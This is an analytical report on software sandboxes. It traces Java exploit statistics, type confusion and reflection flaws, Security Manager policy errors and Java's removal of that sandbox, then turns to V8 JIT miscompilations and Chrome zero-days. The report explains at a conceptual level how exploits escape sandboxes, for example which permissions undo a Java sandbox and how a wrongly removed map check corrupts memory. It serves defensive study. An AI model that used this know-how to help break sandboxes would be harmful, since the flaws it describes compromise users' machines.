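Unsafe reflection leads by only five flaws to four in attack tools, although Gorenc and Spelman call it "by far" the most common type there. Among the flaws in exploit kits, type confusion leads by four to three. That count may be missing a reflection flaw, CVE-2012-4681, which the list marks as absent from exploit kits. *Brewing Up Trouble*, a 2014 report by Singh, Gomez and Malik of the security company FireEye, includes it among the flaws exploited by a kit called Cool. Adding it would make the two types equal. Either way, the reversal is much smaller when we count each flaw once than when we count malware files.

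SC Magazine's *Black Hat* reports that Microsoft researcher Jeong Wook Oh told a 2012 security conference type confusion was the most common class of flaw exploited by Java malware.

### Why attackers preferred a rarer kind of flaw

Gorenc and Spelman say sandbox bypasses are popular because they require little work. Operating systems have two main defenses against memory corruption. Data Execution Prevention stops the processor from running code in memory meant for data, and Address Space Layout Randomization puts the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses. A bypass written purely in Java doesn't have to defeat either, because it switches off the security manager and then runs ordinary Java code.

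WeLiveSecurity's *Java the Hutt meets CVE-2012-1723* (2012) notes that tricks for bypassing such defenses make an exploit less stable and tie it to particular platforms. Java exploits, by contrast, could cross platforms easily. For example, criminals used CVE-2012-0507 to install the Flashback trojan on Apple computers.

Memory corruption flaws in Java were still exploitable. At Pwn2Own 2013, a hacking contest, the organizers offered $20,000 for an exploit against an unpatched Java flaw and expected to see only unsafe reflection. Four contestants won with four different kinds of flaw, two of which were memory corruption. However, an exploit kit has to work on whatever computer visits the page, not just on one known machine as in a contest.

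This explanation accounts for the small share of memory corruption in the malware, but not for why type confusion was more common than unsafe reflection, since exploits for both can be pure Java. The range of Java versions affected matters more there. NIST's *CVE-2012-1723 Detail* lists versions from Java 1.4.2 to Java 7 as vulnerable, and Red Hat's *CVE-2012-0507* lists Java 5, 6 and 7. In Threatpost's *Attackers Target Older Java Bugs*, Oh pointed out that the two newer flaws, CVE-2012-4681 and CVE-2012-5076, affected only Java 7, while many people still used Java 6. Attackers therefore usually added the newer exploits to their packages without removing the older ones.

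Slow patching kept older flaws useful to attackers. Gorenc and Spelman cite the security company Websense's finding that 93 percent of Java installations lacked the latest patch a month after its release. Oracle fixed CVE-2012-1723 in June 2012, and according to Threatpost's *Volume of Malware Targeting Java CVE-2012-1723 Flaw Spikes*, attacks on it rose sharply around July 10. Only one of the four 2012 flaws that Oh examined was a zero-day.

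Attackers also had several months to build type confusion exploits into their kits before they had an unsafe reflection flaw to add. Oracle patched CVE-2012-0507, a type confusion flaw, in February 2012, whereas the reflection flaws on the list of targets became known from August onward. The totals cover so few flaws that one widely copied exploit can determine which class ranks first.

### Type confusion from two origins

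CVE-2012-1723 and CVE-2012-0507 have the same label, but the mistakes behind them were in different parts of Java.

When Java loads a class, the verifier checks most of the bytecode immediately. It postpones some field checks until the code first runs or the JIT compiler translates it. Bytecode has four instructions for reading and writing static and instance fields. A static field belongs to the class, while each object has its own copy of an instance field. Each instruction needs its own check. For example, an instruction for static fields should fail if the field is not static.

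Schierl's *CVE-2012-1723* traces the flaw to a faulty shortcut. Once Java had checked a field for one instruction, it reused that approval for the next instruction that referred to the same field, even if that instruction needed a different check. An instruction for instance fields could then operate on a static field, so Java would look in the wrong place in memory and treat whatever was there as having the field's declared type.

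Red Hat's *CVE-2012-1723 OpenJDK* (2012) likewise attributes the flaw to the code that looks up fields, which did not properly check whether a field was accessible or static. This is a mechanism error because the code incorrectly enforced language rules that were themselves correct.

CVE-2012-0507 was a flaw in AtomicReferenceArray, a library class that lets several threads update an array safely. The class writes to its array through sun.misc.Unsafe, which does not check types. This is harmless if the array can hold any kind of object, as it was supposed to, but Java did not check this when it rebuilt an AtomicReferenceArray from stored data. A guest could supply an array restricted to one type, and the class would put an object of another type into it. Red Hat's *CVE-2012-0507 OpenJDK* (2012) gives the missing check on the array's type as the cause.

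An applet is not allowed to use sun.misc.Unsafe directly. Here the verifier worked correctly, but a trusted class used Unsafe on the applet's behalf, which makes the flaw a host interface error and the class a confused deputy.

Schierl's *Exploiting Type Confusion Vulnerabilities in Oracle JRE (CVE-2011-3521/CVE-2012-0507)* reported that early Java had many type confusion flaws in the verifier, but that developers had since fixed most or all of them and new cases came from trusted library methods. Within months, CVE-2012-1723 was found in the verifier, where it had been since at least Java 1.4. Library cases also continued: Eauvidoum and disk noise describe a type confusion flaw from 2017 in the same package as AtomicReferenceArray, in classes that also relied on sun.misc.Unsafe.

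To see how much the two origins matter, we can use Microsoft's counts of the computers on which its security products detected each exploit in the last quarter of 2012. The labels in the table follow Gorenc and Spelman, and the origins follow the sorting rule.

| Flaw | Computers | Label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2012-1723 | 2,392,818 | Type confusion | Mechanism error |
| CVE-2012-0507 | 940,989 | Type confusion | Host interface error |
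| CVE-2012-4681 | 660,291 | Unsafe reflection | Host interface error |
| CVE-2011-3544 | 443,475 | Least privilege violation | Probably host interface error |
| CVE-2012-5076 | 311,811 | Unsafe reflection | Host interface error |

Type confusion accounts for 70 percent of these detections by label, but by origin they divide almost evenly between one verifier flaw and four library flaws. A quarter earlier, CVE-2012-0507 had more detections than CVE-2012-1723, so host interface errors would have led. The split is approximate because a computer that encountered several exploits appears in several rows, and because Microsoft left detections from the Blackhole exploit kit out of the totals for the two type confusion flaws.

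The difference in origin also affects the count from the 2016 collection. Only 4 of its 61 exploits used type confusion, and all four were counted as mechanism errors. Two of them also relied on serialization. If the mistake behind those two was in a library class, as it was with CVE-2012-0507, host interface errors rise from 34 to 36 and mechanism errors fall from 7 to 5.

Type confusion makes up about 7 percent of that collection, far less than its share of the malware. This is because the collection counts each distinct exploit once, however many criminals copied it, and leans toward reflection and class-loading flaws.

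### Files, computers and victims

Antivirus labels are sometimes wrong. Gorenc and Spelman found that a file they had received as an example of CVE-2012-1723 exploited CVE-2012-5076 instead. Their own classification was also inconsistent, since they list CVE-2012-5076 under unsafe reflection in one place and call it a least privilege violation in another. They expected only a small margin of error in the antivirus labels, but Wang (2013), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, thought it very challenging to identify the flaw behind each sample because there were so many files and malware writers disguised the code.

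If many of the files labeled CVE-2012-1723 actually used CVE-2012-5076, type confusion's lead would shrink, and some attacks would count as host interface errors instead of mechanism errors. One mislabeled specimen is not enough to estimate how often this happened. CVE-2012-1723 also ranked first in Microsoft's separate count at the end of 2012, but that count relied on antivirus detection too, so it may share some of these errors.

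File counts are also a poor measure of how many computers were attacked. Gorenc and Spelman counted files as different if they had different MD5 hashes, which are short fingerprints of a file's contents. Changing a single character produces a new hash. A criminal who uses a tool to disguise the same exploit a thousand times therefore adds a thousand files to the total, even if few people receive them, while an unchanged file that infects thousands of computers is counted once. The January peak could partly reflect greater efforts to evade antivirus software.

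The size of the sample also depends on who collected it. Wang reported that the number of Java exploit samples on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many antivirus engines, rose from 8,000 at the start of 2013 to 300,000 by early March. Gorenc and Spelman's 52,000 files from three years are a small part of what existed. They also restricted the data to flaws from their study period, which they warned might make the figures for early 2011 less accurate.

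Microsoft's count of computers comes closer to measuring exposure, but it does not measure infections either. Microsoft's products block an exploit whether or not the computer is vulnerable to it, and the company cautioned against treating the numbers as counts of successful attacks.

The ranking also varied by year and by the company counting. In Singh and colleagues' 2014 figures, the reflection flaw CVE-2012-4681 appears to lead with 47 percent of detections, followed by two memory corruption flaws from 2013 with 17 and 13 percent. Neither CVE-2012-1723 nor CVE-2012-0507 has its own entry. In Microsoft's data for the second half of 2015, however, CVE-2012-1723 was again the most common Java exploit, more than three years after Oracle patched it. By then Java exploits were in steep decline, largely because browsers were dropping support for applets.

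## How developers configured the Java sandbox and why Java dropped it

Criminals exploited CVE-2012-1723 and CVE-2012-0507 in drive-by attacks, which infect a computer when its user opens a web page. The attacks succeeded against Java's default applet rules, which were strict and already kept applets away from the user's files. The flaws were in the verifier and a library class, so a user with perfect rules and an unpatched Java was still exposed.

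Signed applets were an exception. *JEP 411* (Mullan, 2021) recounts that Java's maintainers let users trust signed applets, which could then access the same resources as a program on the user's own machine. A user who trusted a hostile applet made a policy error, but an attacker with a working exploit did not need the user's trust.

Developers had more opportunities to make policy errors when they wrote the rules themselves. Any Java application could install its own security manager and choose the permissions for each piece of code it ran.

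### Thirty-six applications

In *Evaluating the Flexibility of the Java Sandbox*, Coker, Maass and colleagues (2015) studied what developers did with this freedom. They suspected that Java offered more flexibility than developers needed, and that the extra complexity weakened the sandbox. They searched GitHub and the Qualitas Corpus, a research collection of Java programs, for open-source applications that interact with the security manager, and selected 36. They used one tool to find the code that creates or uses a manager, and another to report changes to the manager while a program ran. They then inspected the code by hand and sorted the applications into four groups.

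| How the application used the security manager | Applications |
|---|---|
| Set one manager and kept it | 7 |
| Changed the manager while running | 8 |
| Could run under a manager that someone else set | 13 |
| Used a manager only in its tests | 8 |

Only 15 of the 36 applications (42 percent) installed a security manager in normal use. The researchers chose applications that dealt with the manager in some way, so the share among Java programs in general must be far lower.

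Some developers installed a manager to intercept calls rather than to confine code. Java consults the manager before many operations, including shutting down the program. Mullan gives the example of NetBeans, a programming environment that installed a custom manager to stop its plugins from closing the whole application. Such a manager can permit everything else, which is fine if nobody relies on it as a sandbox.

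For the 13 applications that could run under someone else's manager, whoever installed the software chose the rules, so the source code can't show what they were. Terse Systems' *Self-Protecting Sandbox using SecurityManager* (2015), a developer's account, describes server applications as usually running with the manager off or with AllPermission, which grants everything. In *JEP 486*, Mullan and Buckley write that few applications enabled the manager and that, in their experience, most of those "blindly grant all permissions". Neither account is based on a count of installations, and Mullan and Buckley were arguing for the manager's removal, but the Terse Systems blogger had the same impression despite wanting to use the sandbox.

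### Permissions that undo a sandbox

AllPermission obviously grants too much, but a much smaller grant can have the same effect. Coker and colleagues call a security manager "defenseless" if its rules include a permission that lets guest code disable or bypass it, and "self-protecting" if they include none. They list seven permissions that defeat the sandbox.

| Permission | Why it undoes the sandbox |
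|---|---|
| Set the security manager | The guest can remove the manager, and the library then skips its checks |
| Set the policy | The guest can write itself new rules |
| Create a class loader | Class loaders assign permissions to the classes they define, so the guest can define a class that has all of them |
| Access the internal "sun" packages | The guest can use powerful restricted classes directly |
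| Change the list of restricted packages | The guest can open those packages for itself |
| Suppress access checks in reflection | The guest can read and change private fields, including those in which a sandbox keeps its own state |
| Write or execute any file | The guest can alter Java's own files or start a program outside the sandbox |

The first two are plainly dangerous. Others look routine, since scripting engines and plugin systems create class loaders and many ordinary libraries use reflection on private fields. A developer who runs a program and adds each permission that an error reports missing can end up with a security manager that gives no protection, without deciding to trust the guest. Mullan notes that some permissions also allow a series of individually safe operations whose overall effect should have required a stronger permission.

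A few projects guarded against the worst case, including Elasticsearch, a search engine that installed a security manager to confine untrusted plugins and limit the damage from exploits. According to Elastic's *Breaking changes in 6.2*, version 6.2 added a startup check that forbids AllPermission in production, because granting it effectively disables the manager. A check for AllPermission alone would miss a policy that granted one of the seven permissions.

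### The FreeMind flaw

One of the studied applications, FreeMind, made this mistake. FreeMind is a program for drawing mind maps, which can contain scripts written in Groovy, a language that runs on Java. People exchange maps, so a script may come from a stranger. FreeMind ran scripts under a custom security manager whose rules let them suppress access checks. Coker and colleagues showed that a script could therefore access a private field in the manager, clear the restrictions stored there, and then run without them.

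No part of Java failed in this case. The library called the security manager, which applied the rule that FreeMind's developers had programmed. Refusing that one permission would have stopped the escape, because the script would then have needed a flaw in Java, such as a type confusion, to change the field. Under the sorting rule, this is a policy error. It could also be read as a mechanism error, because FreeMind's rules were written in program code instead of a policy file, and in code a wrong rule and a wrong check can be the same line.

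The researchers found the flaw and wrote the demonstration themselves, so it isn't evidence that criminals looked for such mistakes. An attacker who broke FreeMind's sandbox could reach only people who opened a malicious mind map, while one who broke the applet sandbox could reach anyone who browsed the web with an old version of Java. That difference probably explains why policy errors are missing from the malware counts better than well-written policies do.

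### Two rules and ten exploits

Coker and colleagues also compared how harmless programs and exploits behaved toward the security manager, and turned the differences into two rules that Java could enforce while a program runs. Both apply once an application has set a self-protecting manager. The first forbids a class from loading any class with more permissions than its own, and the second forbids any change to the manager.

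The rules target the end of an attack. Many of the exploits that Holzinger and colleagues analyzed ended with a fully privileged class removing the security manager. The first rule stops the attack when the privileged class appears, and the second when the manager is about to be removed. In tests, the rules stopped all ten Java 7 exploits taken from Metasploit, and the harmless applications kept working.

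Ten out of ten is a good result, but the sample was small and not random. Even if the ten had been drawn at random from all Java exploits, the result would be compatible, at the 95 percent level, with a true success rate as low as 74 percent. All ten came from one toolkit, whose developers write exploits to take over machines, and all predated the rules, so nobody had written them to avoid the rules.

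Six exploits in the 2016 collection might well pass both rules, and a longer test might have found others like them. Five only disclosed information or crashed the program, which requires no change to the security manager, and the sixth ran a request with full permissions while leaving the manager in place. An attacker who uses memory corruption to run machine code could also bypass the rules, because the code that enforces them runs in the same process.

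The rules also leave the original fault in place. If they had stopped an attack through CVE-2012-0507, AtomicReferenceArray would still have accepted an array of the wrong type, and the next attacker could have looked for another way to exploit the type confusion. The rules are therefore best treated as a second barrier. They are useful in that role because users were slow to install patches and the rules would have worked against flaws that nobody had yet reported.

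These rules do not guard against policy errors. They protect only self-protecting managers, so they would not have protected a program like FreeMind, whose own policy left its manager defenseless.

### From Java 17 to JDK 24

Java's maintainers chose to remove the sandbox instead of repairing it. They publish plans for large changes as JEPs (JDK Enhancement Proposals). In Java 17, released in 2021, Mullan's JEP 411 marked the Security Manager for removal.

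According to Mullan, Java 1.0 had only eight core packages, so the library could feasibly call the security manager before any sensitive operation, and the manager trusted local code and distrusted applets. As the library grew, trusted code gained access to databases, remote servers and reflection, and the maintainers no longer wanted all of it to have full access. In Java 1.2 they made all code untrusted until somebody granted it permissions. The manager then had to stop hostile code from elsewhere and also limit the damage from accidental flaws in local code.

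The first job disappeared with applets. In 2018, Oracle released JDK 11 without the browser plugin that ran them. Mullan thinks the manager never did the second job well, for reasons directly related to policy errors.

A developer who wants to restrict a program's file reads to one directory must also find and grant every other permission the program uses, such as permission to write files, because the security manager blocks any protected operation that hasn't been granted. Java has no way to allow everything except reading other files, so the developer must either write a long, exact list of permissions or grant AllPermission.

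Libraries lengthen the list of permissions, because under stack inspection an application must hold the permissions its libraries need unless they wrap their calls in doPrivileged. Mullan considers that technique far beyond the interest of most developers, who often grant AllPermission to a library's whole file. A third complaint was speed, which is why the Security Manager was off by default for programs started from the command line.

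The library had to support the Security Manager whether or not anyone used it. Mullan and Buckley count over 1,000 methods that had to check permissions and over 1,200 that had to raise their own privileges. Even getting the current local time required raised privileges, because the library reads a time-zone file that the application may not be allowed to read. OpenJDK's library group reviewed every change to these methods with the manager in mind.

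Holzinger, Hermann and colleagues proposed abolishing shortcuts. This was sound engineering, but the extra explicit privilege elevations would have added to the burden that the maintainers gave as their reason for dropping the sandbox.

Mullan adds that the manager could not address 19 of the 25 most dangerous security issues on a 2020 industry list. Most current attacks on servers feed malicious data to trusted code. Mullan and Buckley would rather spend the effort on defenses against these attacks, such as filters that reject harmful data before Java rebuilds objects from it.

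Java removed the manager in stages. Java 17 printed a warning whenever a program enabled it, and Java 18 blocked running programs from installing one unless the user had opted in. Mullan (2024), in *Integrated*, recorded the final change on November 12, 2024, for JDK 24. About 95 percent of that change was updates to tests and specifications. Trying to start Java with a manager now causes an error, and the program does not run.

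Old software still calls the remaining methods, so the maintainers had to decide how those methods should behave. They made the manager's own check methods refuse every request so that a program relying on them fails visibly instead of running unprotected. Elsewhere, the library reports that no manager exists. Oracle's *The Security Manager Is Permanently Disabled* lists the method that returns the current manager as always returning null, the condition that most of the 2016 exploits aimed to create.

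Mullan and Buckley cite the quiet reception of the Java 17 warnings as evidence that hardly anyone cared. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because they expect that organizations that prize stability may never upgrade to JDK 24, and people who stay on an old version don't see the warnings. A count of projects also doesn't measure how many people use them. Mullan's short list of applications that shipped with their own policy files includes Elasticsearch, which many organizations run.

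### The case for a simple outer sandbox

Oracle advises confining the entire Java process from outside. Its guide suggests containers, which give a program its own restricted view of the operating system; hypervisors, which run separate virtual machines on one computer; or operating system features such as Linux's seccomp, which limits the requests a program may make to the system's core.

Inside Java's *Security and Sandboxing Post SecurityManager*, an opinion piece by a member of Oracle's Java team, makes the fullest argument for this. It distinguishes "shallow" sandboxes, which limit the functions the guest may call, from "deep" ones, which let the guest call those functions but block sensitive operations, such as writing to a particular file. A deep sandbox is easier to get right for a large application, because it requires analyzing a limited number of operations instead of possibly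 hundreds of thousands of functions.

Deep sandboxes can be simple or path-dependent. A simple one allows or refuses an operation regardless of how the program reached it. The Security Manager was path-dependent, so it could refuse a write requested through one function and allow the same write through another. The article attributes the Security Manager's problems to this path dependence, because the permissions a program needs then depend on the internals of the program and all its libraries. Any update can change those permissions, and someone must then work them out and assess them again. Few people do, and a sandbox with the wrong rules is worse than none because it gives its owner a false sense of security.

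I find this persuasive as an account of Java's policy errors, but a simple sandbox needs rules too. The article mentions that Amazon analyzes the policies for its simple sandboxes with formal methods, a kind of mathematical proof. Configuration errors in AI agent tools show that the rules for an outer barrier can also be wrong.

An outer sandbox also continues to restrict an attacker who has taken over the Java process, whether by removing the security manager or by running machine code. With one in place, most of the exploits in the 2016 collection would have given the attacker control of the Java process but left another barrier to break.

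A container cannot give two pieces of code in the same process different permissions. A search server has to read its own index and talk to the other servers in its cluster, so its container must allow both. A malicious or careless plugin inside the server then gets the same access, whereas the Security Manager could give it less. The article proposes a shallow sandbox that offers plugins only a small set of functions, and adds that mixing trusted and untrusted code in one process is a hard problem in any case.

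### What the remaining users built

Reactions to JEP 411 divided roughly by whether people ran other people's code. InfoQ's *OpenJDK Proposes SecurityManager Deprecation* (2021) quotes Arjan Tijms, security lead of the Jakarta EE server platform, who had long argued against using the SecurityManager on servers and found it awkward to run untrusted code on one's own server. The article also names the search projects Solr, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch among those affected, since their plugins run inside the server.

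OpenSearch's discussion began when the contributor reta (2021), in *[RFC] Replace Java Security Manager (JSM)* reported that the server no longer started on a preview of Java 18. Fellow contributor Robert Muir thought it a bad idea to remove the manager without first providing a replacement, ideally one that is on by default, because Java was "filled with security landmines". Muir did not defend every detail of the old design, and considered the minimum to be something like the pledge function of the OpenBSD operating system, with which a whole process gives up abilities it does not need, such as starting other programs. Muir also recommended much of what Oracle did, including tighter settings in systemd, the service manager on most Linux systems, so that attempts to exploit a flaw that exposes arbitrary files would fail with an operating system error.

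In an exchange with Bateman (2024), in *New candidate JEP*, the developer Lothar Kimmeringer objected that relying on features of one operating system to sandbox code would destroy the platform independence for which his company had chosen Java 20 years earlier. Bateman, an Oracle engineer, suggested Java agents, programs that rewrite other Java code as it loads and can insert a check before a chosen call. Loïc Mathieu, writing to Buckley (2024), in *JEP proposed to target JDK 24*, asked for a smaller tool, a block of code within which a plugin could not start programs or access files outside its working folder. Mullan and Buckley had already ruled out a general replacement because they thought the uses were too varied to justify maintaining one.

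The search projects therefore wrote their own replacements for the Security Manager. OpenSearch's maintainers considered systemd, a Java agent, and GraalVM, a Java runtime with sandboxing features. A developer offered a fork of OpenJDK that kept the Security Manager, but another contributor answered that a fork was not a long-term solution and that cloud providers would need convincing. Kumar and Perkins (2025) write in *Finding Alternatives to Security Manager* that OpenSearch stood to lose control over plugins' access to files, network connections and class loading, as well as protection against flaws in the packages it depends on.

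OpenSearch 3.0 replaced the Security Manager with a Java agent that intercepts sensitive calls. The agent still searches the call stack to see whose code made the request, so it needs a marker that tells it where to stop, just as the Security Manager's stack inspection needed doPrivileged. Java's marker is due for removal, so cwperks (2025) proposed OpenSearch equivalents of the class that provides it. The agent's library of checks is much smaller, but its decisions still depend on the call path, which Oracle's side blames for the Security Manager's complexity.

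Elastic, the company behind Elasticsearch, replaced the Security Manager in version 9.0.0 with its own mechanism, Entitlements, to keep a similar level of protection. Each plugin declares the abilities it needs. One purpose is to limit the damage from remote code execution, according to Elastic's *Creating classic plugins*. One entitlement covers creating and changing threads. Elastic's *Entitlements* says that plugins rarely need it but that many third-party libraries do, such as a widely used HTTP client. A plugin's author may therefore have to grant an ability because a library uses it internally, which is a small instance of the problem Mullan described.

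Apache Solr's developers were still discussing a replacement in 2026. The proposal adapts the OpenSearch agent and restricts file access, outgoing connections, shutting down the server, and starting other programs. It doesn't rely on the operating system alone because the usual Linux tools don't cover Windows or macOS. In the first release, the agent would only log violations unless administrators turned blocking on. According to the proposal, this is no worse than having no enforcement on Java 24, and it lets administrators find out what their plugins need before anything breaks. Until they turn blocking on, though, a plugin could still read a forbidden file, which would be a policy error.

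## Browser attacks caught in the wild

Chrome already does roughly what Oracle now recommends for Java, using the operating system to confine the process that runs its JavaScript engine, V8. To install spyware through a web page, an attacker has to get past both V8 and the operating system's restrictions.

### One flaw to get in, another to get out

In a typical attack, the victim opens a malicious page, often through a link in a message. A script in the page exploits a flaw in the code that handles web content, very often in V8, and runs the attacker's machine code in the renderer process. The renderer has few rights, so the attacker needs a second flaw in something the renderer can communicate with. According to GitHub's *Getting RCE in Chrome with incorrect side effect in the JIT compiler*, attackers look for one in the operating system or in the browser process, which manages the renderers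 and has far more rights.

Some attacks need a third flaw. GitHub cites a set of exploits that Google's Threat Analysis Group traced to spyware vendors. The attackers used CVE-2022-3723 to take control of the renderer and CVE-2022-4135 to escape from it. They then used a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system, to take control of the rest of the device.

The two stages count as separate escapes under the sorting rule. Chrome's notices usually say that a first-stage flaw lets an attacker run code "inside the sandbox", meaning inside the renderer.

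### How a compiler reads an object wrongly

V8 first runs a function in a slow, general way and records what kinds of values it receives. If the function runs often, V8's optimizing compiler, TurboFan, uses that record to produce fast machine code for those kinds of values. The fast code checks that each value is of the expected kind, and V8 goes back to the slow version if one isn't.

For objects, the check concerns how their fields are laid out in memory. A JavaScript program can add or remove fields at any time, so V8 gives each object a "map" that records where its fields are. Code that knows the map can fetch a field by its position instead of searching for its name. If a function uses the same object twice and nothing in between can change the object, one map check is enough. TurboFan therefore marks which operations have side effects, meaning that they might change an object, and leaves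 out repeated checks after operations marked as having none.

Suppose a script stores a parcel's weight of 5 and height of 7 in an object. The layouts below are invented and much simpler than V8's. Slots are units of memory, counted from the start of the object. The compact layout is fast, and the dictionary layout makes adding fields easier.

| Slot | Compact layout | Dictionary layout |
|---|---|---|
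| 0 | Map: compact | Map: dictionary |
| 1 | Weight: 5 | Entries in use: 2 |
| 2 | Height: 7 | Room for entries: 4 |
| 3 and 4 | | "Weight", 5 |
| 5 and 6 | | "Height", 7 |
| 7 to 10 | | Empty, room for two more entries |

A function reads the parcel's weight, performs some other operation, and then sets the height to 1,000. Compiled for the compact layout, it takes five steps:

1. Check that slot 0 says "compact".
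2. Read the weight from slot 1.
3. Perform the other operation.
4. Check slot 0 again.
5. Write 1,000 into slot 2.

If the compiler has marked the operation in step 3 as having no side effects, it treats step 4 as redundant and removes it. If that mark is wrong and step 3 converts the parcel to the dictionary layout, step 5 still writes 1,000 into slot 2, but that slot now holds the dictionary's capacity. V8 would then accept positions as far as slot 2,002, though the parcel still ends at slot 10. The next time the script looks up a field, the bounds check works correctly but uses the false size, so V8 may read memory that belongs to another object.

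CVE-2023-3420, the flaw that GitHub's post explains, follows nearly this pattern. The operation in the middle was a stack check, which V8 puts in loops so that long ones pause for other tasks. TurboFan marked the check as having no side effects. But one of those tasks could be installing code that V8 had just compiled in the background, which could switch an object from the compact layout to the dictionary layout. After the loop, the code that was already running used the object without checking its map again. A researcher found this flaw and reported it to Google in June 2023.

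Attackers did use CVE-2020-6418, a flaw of the same kind that leads directly to type confusion. V8 stores some arrays as plain numbers and others as references to objects, which are memory addresses. Creating an object can run the script's own code, which can switch an existing array from references to numbers. According to Glazunov of Google's Project Zero, the TurboFan compiler treated creating an object as if it could change only the new object. After such a switch, the compiled code used a number chosen by the script as an address. Google's one-line patch makes the compiler stop relying on earlier information about an object's layout after such an operation.

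Both flaws are miscompilations, and therefore mechanism errors.

### Why a memory-safe language does not remove the flaw

The V8 team explains in *The V8 Sandbox* why a language such as Rust, which prevents a program from reading or writing outside its own objects, would not be enough to protect V8. Their example is an invented function that replaces some of the numbers in an array with words. The function first has to convert each element to a number, and the conversion can run the script's own code, which can shrink the array. If the function doesn't check the length again, it writes past the end.

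If that function were written in C++, rewriting it in Rust would probably prevent the error. But if it were written in JavaScript, the JIT compiler could wrongly remove the second length check as unnecessary. Writing the JIT compiler in Rust would not prevent this, as Wasmtime's miscompilation on 64-bit ARM processors showed, because the bad write happens in machine code that Rust's compiler never checks.

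Turning off the JIT compilers would be only a partial solution. According to the V8 team, roughly half of the exploited flaws in V8 were in one of its compilers. The rest were in other parts, such as the interpreter, the parser and the garbage collector, which frees memory that the script no longer uses. Zero Day Engineering describes CVE-2024-4761, a flaw from a 2024 attack that appears to be outside the compilers. When copying into an object, V8 ran a few checks and then treated the object as an ordinary JavaScript object, but a WebAssembly object could also pass those checks. The patch added the missing check.

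The V8 team estimates that dropping the engine's compilers and rewriting everything else in a safe language would make demanding computations take 1.5 to 10 times as long, or more. Memory tagging, a hardware feature that labels each piece of memory and blocks access through a pointer with a different label, wouldn't help much. Scripts can work out the labels from side effects of how the processor runs, and V8's shortened pointers have no space for them. The team's approach is to add another barrier inside the renderer, which should confine memory errors to V8's heap, where V8 keeps the script's objects.

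### Four compiler flaws in one campaign

Project Zero discovered a watering hole attack in early 2020, in which attackers had placed exploits on websites their targets were likely to visit. Glazunov found that the Chrome exploits used four flaws, all in V8's JIT compilers.

| Flaw | What the compiler wrongly assumed | Chrome versions the exploits targeted |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2017-5070 | Two references could not point to the same array if one of them was a constant | 37–58 |
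| CVE-2020-6418 | Creating an object changes no other object | 60–63, 68–72, 78–80 |
| CVE-2019-5782 | A function receives at most 65,534 arguments | 63–67 |
| CVE-2019-13764 | A loop counter cannot become "not a number", a special value for undefined results | 69–79 |

The first two caused the compiler to remove a map check that was still necessary, as in the parcel example. The last two involve the compiler's predictions about the range of values a number can take. If the compiler concludes that an array index can never be too large, it removes the bounds check on that index. In CVE-2019-5782, one way of calling a function allowed more arguments than the compiler expected, so a script could use an unchecked index past the end of an array.

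Glazunov gives several reasons why attackers like JIT flaws. They usually lead to a reliable exploit without a separate flaw to defeat Address Space Layout Randomization. Most are almost interchangeable, so an attacker can adapt an old exploit to a new flaw. They also work in web workers, separate threads where a script has its own part of V8's memory, which makes exploits more predictable. Criminals who attacked Java preferred sandbox bypasses for similar reasons.

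The attackers also switched between flaws. Their exploit for CVE-2020-6418 stopped working after a small internal change in Chrome 64. There was an obvious workaround, but they moved to CVE-2019-5782 instead, and they returned to the first flaw after another change broke the second. Glazunov concludes that they used at least three of the four flaws as zero-days and twice gave up a good zero-day for a slightly better one.

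This evidence comes from a single well-funded, skilled group. It shows that such a group could rely on compiler flaws for years, but not what other attackers were using. The flaws weren't unusual, since outside researchers had independently found three of the four and reported them to Google.

### The first stage from 2021 to 2026

The V8 team reviewed every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023. All of them started with memory corruption in a renderer process, and 60 percent of those first flaws were in V8. That figure does not separate out JIT flaws, but if compilers accounted for about half of V8's flaws here too, about 30 percent of the exploits would have started with a compiler flaw.

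Google's yearly reviews of zero-days provide more recent figures. In the latest, *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days in 2025 across all kinds of software. Cybersecurity Help's *Cyber spies responsible for largest share of zero-day exploitation, says Google* gives the browser figures from the previous review.

| Year | Zero-days in all products | Zero-days in browsers | Browser share |
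|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 17 | 17% |
| 2024 | 78 | 11 | 14% |
| 2025 | 90 | 8 or fewer | Under 10% |

Chrome's count of exploited zero-days doesn't show the same clear decline. Codekeeper's *Google Patches Eight Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited Throughout 2025* lists eight, and Google's review can have counted at most eight for all browsers together. Google's reviewers probably put some of Chrome's eight under another heading, such as operating systems. Chrome had reached eight again by November 10, 2026, according to *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026).

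| Part of Chrome | Exploited flaws in 2026 | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|
| V8 | 4 | CVE-2026-3910, -11645, -85046, -87491 |
| Graphics (Skia and Dawn) | 2 | CVE-2026-3909, -5281 |
| Page styling (CSS) | 1 | CVE-2026-2441 |
| XML | 1 | CVE-2026-125350 |

Three of these are use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Expert Insights' *Google Patches Chrome Zero-Day With CVSS 8.8 Rating* (2026) describes the one in the styling code, which Google fixed in February. Vulners' *New Chrome Zero-Day CVE-2026-5281 Under Active Exploitation* reports another in Dawn, which handles graphics for web pages. The third is the XML flaw. SecurityWeek's *Chrome 146 Update Patches Two Exploited Zero-Days* reports that the Skia flaw, which Google patched in March together with a V8 flaw, let an attacker write out of bounds.

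Google fixed the other three V8 flaws in June and September. The June flaw was an out-of-bounds read and write (Help Net Security, *Google patches Chrome zero-day exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-11645)*). The September flaws were a type confusion (Help Net Security, *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*) and an out-of-bounds write (Paganini, 2026, *Google fixes the seventh actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026*). So at least seven of the eight flaws involve memory corruption or type confusion.

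V8 accounts for half of the exploited Chrome flaws in both 2025 and 2026. The earlier figure of 60 percent isn't directly comparable because it counts only the flaw that began each attack, while the later figures also include flaws used in the second stage. Three of the 2025 flaws appear to be second-stage ones, and excluding them would leave V8 with four of the remaining five. If both graphics flaws in 2026 were also second-stage flaws, V8 would have four of six. These numbers are tiny, but I see no sign in them that attackers are losing interest in V8.

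These descriptions don't show how many of the V8 flaws were compiler errors, either. "Out-of-bounds write" describes only the effect, which would be the same whether TurboFan marked an operation incorrectly or hand-written code lacked a check. Google also restricts access to the details of a flaw until most users have the fix.

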